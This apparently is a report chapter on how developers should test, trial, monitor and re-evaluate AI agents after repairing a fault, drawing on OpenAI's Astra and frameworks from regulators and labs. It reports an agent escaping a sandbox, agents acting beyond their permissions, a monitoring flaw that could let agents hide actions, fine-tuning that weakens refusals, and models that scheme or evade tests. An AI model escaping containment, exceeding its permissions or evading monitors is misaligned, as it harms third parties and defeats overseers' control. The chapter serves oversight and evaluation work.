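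Regression tests check that the repair has not brought back old faults or damaged useful abilities. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI retested all the jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) it had found in earlier rounds, and began a new round of attacks with its latest automated attackers. New attacks are necessary because a developer has usually trained its model or filters against the old ones. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still worked on Astra, which is why OpenAI did not rely on refusals alone.

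Tests of useful work should run for as long as the work itself. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including long-running agent tasks and tasks with no direct connection to hacking. If a monitor wrongly stops an agent once per 100 hours on average, it will interrupt about 21 per cent of day-long sessions and 81 per cent of week-long ones. An agent built to work alone for a week would then seldom finish without help, but an hour-long test would almost never reveal the problem.

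Testers should also repeat the full-strength test as they ran it on the original system, once with the new safeguards on and once with them off. If the model is as dangerous as before and only the monitor has improved, the developer can still return the model to use. But the developer should then treat a failure of the monitor as a reason to stop using the model immediately.

### How much does a clean trial prove?

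Once the system passes these tests, a limited group can start using it. Suppose the original agent caused one incident per 1,000 sessions, and the repaired agent completes 3,000 sessions without any. If the repair had changed nothing and the sessions were independent, the chance of this result would be

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

A trial of 3,000 sessions with no incidents is fairly good evidence that incidents have become rarer. If 50 employees each run four sessions a day, the trial takes 15 days.

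The trial is much weaker evidence that the fault has gone. An agent that still causes one incident per 2,000 sessions has about a 22 per cent chance of completing the trial without one. An agent whose incident rate has not changed has the same chance of appearing incident-free if the monitor now misses half the incidents. This is a realistic possibility because retraining can make misbehaviour harder to recognise.

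The trial sessions also need to resemble those in which the fault appeared. Suppose the original sessions lasted ten hours, so the agent caused one incident per 10,000 hours, but the trial consists of 3,000 ten-minute sessions, or only 500 hours. Even if incidents were equally likely in every hour, an unrepaired agent would have a 95 per cent chance of passing. Its chance might be even higher, because the long-running agent needed about an hour to escape the sandbox. Testers should count hours of comparable work as well as sessions.

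The first users may be unusual too, because engineers who know about the fault are likely to write careful instructions and avoid risky tasks. The developer can correct for this by drawing some of the trial's tasks at random from the work people gave the original agent.

Even carefully designed small trials will miss some faults. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions will appear about once every 50 days at 200 sessions a day, but about 20 times a day at 200,000. The developer should widen access in steps and check the monitor's results at each one. It should also avoid adding users and permissions in the same step, because if incidents then increase, it will be hard to tell which change caused the increase.

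OpenAI planned to widen access to Astra's hacking abilities separately from access to the model as a whole. A small group of testers would get the advanced abilities first, followed by users of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems. This is sensible, but good results from customers with the restricted version cannot justify giving others the less restricted one, so each group's version needs its own tests and trial.

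### Monitoring and a rule for stopping again

A monitor has to act faster than the harm it is meant to prevent. In OpenAI's internal system, detectors that read a model's internal activity check every piece of text it produces and pass possible problems to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects suspicious activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so the whole process could take about an hour, and an agent can do a lot in that time.

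Some protections should therefore work without waiting for a person. The monitoring that OpenAI planned for Astra's public version can automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues. When a customer's own software runs the model, the task stops. Stopping is the safer default for an agent working overnight, when nobody may be there to review the action.

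OpenAI estimates that monitoring at this level adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it covers, though the increase varies between workloads. A developer under pressure to cut costs might later monitor only a sample of sessions. The developer should treat this reduction as a change to the repaired system, because an agent that was safe to use when every session was monitored may not be safe when only one in ten is.

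Before the system returns, the developer should also decide what would trigger another pause. The table shows how two possible rules would work in a trial of 3,000 independent sessions, assuming the monitor detects every incident.

| Incidents after the repair | Chance of stopping, if one incident is enough | Chance of stopping, if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 sessions (no improvement) | 95% | 80% |
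| 1 in 2,000 | 78% | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 4% |

Stopping a trial after one incident catches nearly every failed repair, but it also ends about a quarter of the trials in which the repair cut incidents by 90 per cent. Waiting for a second incident avoids most of these unnecessary stops but lets one in five failed repairs through. The choice depends on how serious the incident is. A developer can wait for a second case of an agent posting results in the wrong channel, but it should stop after a single break-in at another company.

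The rule should specify who can stop the system and what will replace it. The previous version has the original fault, so restoring it, as developers usually do when a software update fails, would bring the fault back. The developer may instead need to use an older model, a version with fewer permissions, or no agent at all. It should also rehearse stopping the system. OpenAI missed one checkpoint when it shut down the research family behind the July attack, and a rehearsal might have revealed that its list of running models was incomplete.

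Developers can also discover incidents long after they happen. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The stopping rule should therefore count incidents found later in old logs, as well as those that set off an alarm at the time.

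### Who checks the repair?

A developer that repairs its own system, writes the tests and decides when to resume use has an interest in finding that the repair worked. OpenAI let outsiders examine part of its safeguards in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff.

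METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but in their summary, published on 22 October, they said they had not verified the fixes. The review is good evidence that outsiders can find flaws a developer has missed, but it provides no independent evidence that OpenAI fixed them.

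The day before the review began, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention since the long-running agent's return. The findings make that statement weaker evidence if the agent's sessions relied on the same monitoring, because circumvention could then have happened without OpenAI seeing it. The evaluators did not report that any agent had used the vulnerability.

The public learned only part of what the two researchers found. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Some secrecy is reasonable while flaws remain unfixed, but readers can't judge how much the omissions matter if they don't know where they are.

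OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research; METR; Transluce, which studies AI behaviour and evaluations; and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the assessors can use model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems.

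Apollo Research will send six people for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs during internal use and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. According to thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain publicly how any removal affects its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do in the summer.

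METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. If this is the run that OpenAI held back in August, METR will provide the outside check that was missing when the run restarted. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and cheating. That could be especially useful for repairs, since a repair can look successful because the tests are poor. However, thezvi reports that Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

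Critics say the arrangements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes her complaint that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list.

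Access to staff matters when outsiders check a repair. In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, some OpenAI employees saw warning signs whose importance the leaders of the response did not understand. An assessor who reads only the official record of an incident may test the repair against the same incomplete account of the fault. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which would include its conditions for ending a pause.

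Verifying a single repair is a smaller job than assessing a whole company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders try to confirm or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. After a repair, the claim might be that the agent exceeds its permissions in fewer than 1 per cent of held-out scenarios with the monitor off. An assessor would need the checkpoints from before and after the repair, a suitable test environment, scenarios the developer had never seen, and the right to publish the result even if the repair had failed. The assessor should test the repaired system before the developer resumes, when a bad result can still delay the return. OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, which left outsiders no chance to test its claims first.

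## Which changes to a model require a new evaluation?

A developer should run some tests after any change to a model's weights, instructions, tools or safeguards, but it can't run a full evaluation every time. Companies and regulators therefore set triggers, the conditions under which a developer must test again. Most triggers are based on growth in ability, so a small retraining that makes a model behave worse may not meet them. Neither the main company frameworks nor the EU rules expressly require a developer to test a faulty system before repairing it.

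### Five triggers and what they miss

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers typically plan to evaluate models during training and both before and after deployment. Five kinds of trigger determine when those evaluations happen.

| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Added training compute | Compute has grown fourfold | Short fine-tunes, new tools, better prompts |
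| Elapsed time | Six months have passed | Changes made soon after the last test |
| Measured change in ability | A benchmark score has jumped | Changes in what the model tends to do |
| New tools or uses | An agent gains internet access | Changes to the weights |
| An incident | An agent breaks into a server | Faults that nobody has noticed |

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, called for testing for dangerous abilities at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* defended this short interval, noting that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. Another ability might emerge over a threefold increase, so a developer that tested only after each fourfold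 increase could miss the whole change.

Even a short interval between evaluations is far too long for repairs if it is measured in training compute. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on about 2 trillion tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version on roughly 50,000 short examples from the Alpaca collection. At a generous 200 tokens each, that is 10 million tokens, or one 200,000th of the original training. The fine-tuned model answered harmful requests far more often. A developer could repeat that fine-tuning about 600,000 times before triggering a rule that requires a new evaluation after a fourfold increase in training compute.

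Re-evaluating a model on a fixed schedule also captures the effects of better prompts and harnesses. But if a developer updates a model every week and tests it every six months, a fault introduced by an update will affect users for about three months, on average, before the next test.

Measuring ability directly avoids some of these problems, if the measure is a good one. In December 2026, InfoCom reported that OpenAI's leaders had proposed industry-wide capability limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, perplexity is

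exp[−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ]

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct token a 25 per cent chance has a perplexity of 4, which falls to 2 if the chance is 50 per cent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, and for the first limit it wants to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Using other evaluations is sensible because a repair could make an agent more likely to exceed its permissions without affecting how well it predicts text.

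New tools and uses are the easiest changes to use as a trigger for a new evaluation, since somebody usually has to approve them. But an agent can gain abilities without the developer doing anything, for example when an outside service it already uses adds a way to make payments. An incident is the clearest reason to test again, but the harm may already have happened, and staff have to recognise the incident first. OpenAI's on-call staff failed to do this in June 2026.

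The best policy combines the triggers. A developer can run a short set of capability, propensity and safeguard tests after every change, then a full evaluation if any result changes by more than the noise measured in its baseline. It should compare each version with the last one it fully evaluated. If it compares each version only with the previous one and investigates drops of more than 3 points, ten updates that each lower the score by 1 point will lower it by 10 without triggering an investigation. After repairing a serious fault, the developer should run the full evaluation regardless of the short tests' results.

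### What the company frameworks require

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI evaluates any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already covers the risks. Examples include every frontier model planned for release, agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability. A footnote covers models that OpenAI fine-tunes, distils (trains a smaller model to imitate) or quantizes (compresses by storing the weights less precisely). If the original model was below the "High" threshold, the new one ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly.

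This is a reasonable way to look for dangerous new abilities, but it would miss a fine-tune that weakens refusals without adding any ability. It also depends on what the company expects before it tests. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports Pachocki's explanation that no monitoring was running on the model that escaped in July because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. A developer could skip an evaluation for the same reason.

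OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level, but it placed Astra at that level on 1 September under the existing framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and EU law, has broader triggers. OpenAI must update its risk report for a model covered by the EU AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. The framework's examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a use that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model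 or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed.

For its most capable models, OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the report. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer. Under the first exemption, OpenAI could skip the update for a model that is no more capable but behaves worse, unless someone notices the change and applies the broader rule. The second exemption makes more sense for a model that is about to be withdrawn than for one that customers will keep using after its successor is released.

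Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to require a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation. The six-month rule was useful because it covered many small changes that no compute trigger would catch. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0, which centres on roadmaps for safety work and periodic risk reports. These reports can cover a wider range of dangers than a fixed list of tests, but a repair made between reports still needs its own evaluation.

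The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a further risk assessment of an updated model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The company also sets alert thresholds, test results that warn that a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes the company's rule that internal safety councils review and approve the response plan when a model reaches one of these thresholds. Like those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, these conditions suit a more powerful successor better than a retrained model of about the same ability.

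### The European rules

The EU AI Act treats AI systems built for particular purposes separately from the general-purpose models inside them. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, such a system, for example software that screens job applicants, will need a new conformity assessment (a check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a company retrains its screening software to stop rejecting people with career gaps, and the retraining affects accuracy for other applicants, the company will probably need a new assessment.

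General-purpose models have different rules. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model that its original developer trains further is still the same model, and the developer's duties continue throughout its life. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, and that model is in the Act's systemic-risk category, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ calculations. The Act presumes that a model belongs in that category at 10²⁵ calculations.

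The one-third rule spares small companies from documenting an entire model just because they fine-tuned it for their own customers, but it is a very weak safety trigger. The fine-tune that weakened Llama-2's refusals would have needed to be more than 60,000 times larger to reach a third of the model's original training compute. A business could therefore weaken a leading model's refusals through fine-tuning without taking on a provider's duty to evaluate it, though other rules may apply if the business uses the model in a high-risk system.

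The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the Act, has the most useful triggers for re-evaluating a model after repairs. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to update a model's risk report after material changes in capabilities, propensities, tools or use, and after serious incidents or near misses. When a developer changes a model deliberately, it must complete the full risk assessment and update the report before making the changed model available. The code also calls for evaluations with tools and harnesses that match the expected use, which is close to testing at full intended capability.

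These requirements cover testing after a repair but do not call for a baseline test beforehand. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires staff to investigate the root cause, scope and impact of an incident, which might involve testing the faulty model but doesn't have to. The AI Act's nearest equivalent is a rule about preserving evidence. When a provider investigates a serious incident with a high-risk system, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider could comply by giving notice and then changing the system without testing it, but the authorities would at least have a chance to ask for the original.

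### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI obtain approval for future updates when they apply to sell a device. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, sets out how the device will be retrained and tested and what results are acceptable, and assesses the benefits and risks of each change. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A significant change outside the plan may need a new application.

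Suppose a company sells software that detects bleeding in brain scans and plans to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. The company could commit to testing each update on 300 scans with confirmed bleeding, from hospitals that supplied no training data. Under this commitment, it would release an update only if the 95 per cent interval for the detection rate was entirely above 90 per cent. If the software finds 282 of the 300 bleeds, the interval starts at about 91 per cent and the company can release the update. If it finds 276, the detection rate is still 92 per cent, but the interval starts at about 89 per cent, so the company must keep the old version. Because software could find every bleed by flagging every scan, the plan would also need a limit on false alarms.

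The FDA's guidance also asks the maker to compare each changed version of the device with the unchanged version. Of the rules discussed here, this comes closest to a baseline requirement, although it is meant to assess planned improvements rather than investigate a fault.

Developers of general-purpose models could use the same method for repairs they make often, such as retraining a filter on new jailbreaks or adding examples of refusals in another language. For each type of repair, the developer would specify the permitted training data, the held-out tests, the acceptable loss of useful ability and the point at which it would abandon the update. The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them in the original assessment.

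The method works less well for unexpected faults, because a developer can specify in advance the steps it will follow when one appears, but not the repair itself. A bleeding detector also differs from a general-purpose agent in having one purpose and a correct answer for each scan. If retraining goes wrong, the detector will miss bleeds or raise false alarms, but an agent might start doing something unrelated to its task, such as looking for passwords. An agent's plan would therefore need tests of behaviour unrelated to the repair and a rule that any serious unexpected result cancels the advance approval. The FDA can also reject a medical company's acceptance criteria, whereas an AI developer that writes and approves its own plan can make the criteria as easy to meet as it wants.

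### Safety cases after retraining

METR's template requires a structured argument, called a safety case, before further training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counts fine-tuning and applying safeguards as development. By that definition, a developer needs a safety case for a repair as well as for the original model.

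Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, show how such an argument might work. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer did not intend, and break the risk into three probabilities:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes the outcome, if it schemes)

Suppose a developer has evidence that these three probabilities are at most 50, 10 and 2 per cent, so the overall risk is at most 1 in 1,000. If the developer then retrains the model, its tests of whether the model will scheme no longer apply. Until it repeats them, it has to allow for the second probability being 100 per cent, which raises the upper limit on the overall risk to 1 in 100. If the retraining also invalidates its tests of the monitor meant to stop the model, the limit rises to 1 in 2. The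 model may be no more dangerous than before, but the developer can no longer support its claim that the risk is at most 1 in 1,000. Balesni and colleagues warn that numerical estimates of this kind would very likely be inaccurate at present, so the formula is more useful for finding gaps in an argument than for calculating the risk.

| Argument in the safety case | Evidence behind it | What the developer must do after retraining |
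|---|---|---|
| The model cannot scheme | It fails tests of the reasoning that scheming requires | Repeat the tests with full elicitation |
| It could not cause serious harm if it tried | It fails dangerous tasks with no safeguards in place | Repeat the tasks with full elicitation |
| Safeguards would stop it | Testers could not get past them | Attack the safeguards again, using the new model |
| Tests would have revealed scheming | It behaves well when offered chances to misbehave | Repeat the tests and check whether it recognises them |
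| Its training was unlikely to produce scheming | The training lacked features known to cause it | Rewrite the argument to include the repair |

A good safety case therefore tells a developer which tests to repeat, as long as the developer recorded which evidence supports each step.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety documentation for frontier reinforcement learning runs. Ideally, the documentation would meet the standard of a safety case, but the company called this "an aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet be as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

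*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives the most detailed account of OpenAI's safety guidelines for training. The documentation has to cover the model's alignment training, the sandbox that contains it and the monitoring of its actions. Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report on any weaknesses, with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the training run.

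Even after a run is approved, the developer must have a plan to pause all affected runs immediately if a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. A run also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. A trigger based on new findings is better than one based on compute or the calendar because it links new testing to the reasons people thought the run was safe.

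Under the guidelines, researchers should also look for the cause of a serious alignment failure. They can use targeted ablations, which remove part of the training to see whether the fault disappears, or resampling, which runs the model repeatedly from the same point to see how often it makes the same choice. Resampling the faulty model would provide part of the baseline that other frameworks omit. In 卜's account, however, the guidelines do not require researchers to finish this work before the repair, and they do not mention measuring the model's useful abilities.

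The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's proposal applies only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. A repair made with a new system prompt or wider permissions would therefore fall outside it. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

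Six months before OpenAI's proposal, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) objected in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most AI safety cases start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong. In other industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because the planes didn't crash in tests.

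This criticism applies strongly to repairs. A developer that reports only that the retrained model passed its tests leaves out why the fault arose, why the developer chose this repair and what else the repair might affect. Feakins and colleagues recommend keeping a hazard log, a running record of each danger and what the developer has done about it. For a repaired agent, the log might record that the agent ignored restrictions in long sessions because it lost track of its instructions, that the developer retrained it to remember them, and that it still breaks the restrictions in 1 per cent of held-out runs. Someone must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

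OpenAI's proposal addresses part of this criticism, since it covers training data, containment and monitoring as well as tests of the finished model. The dissenting report also makes it harder to turn the safety case into what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. But Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the others. That objection applies to a safety case limited to reinforcement learning. For example, a developer might accept a model's habit of working around restrictions because the training sandbox can contain it, then release the model to customers whose computers have no such sandbox.

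The engineers' methods also have limits. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative techniques from older industries to work poorly on AI models, whose behaviour is uncertain and varies from run to run. AI developers also have no equivalent of the established standard that car makers can use to decide how much risk reduction a component needs. A safety case can show which claim about a repaired model depends on which test, but somebody still has to decide what test result is good enough.
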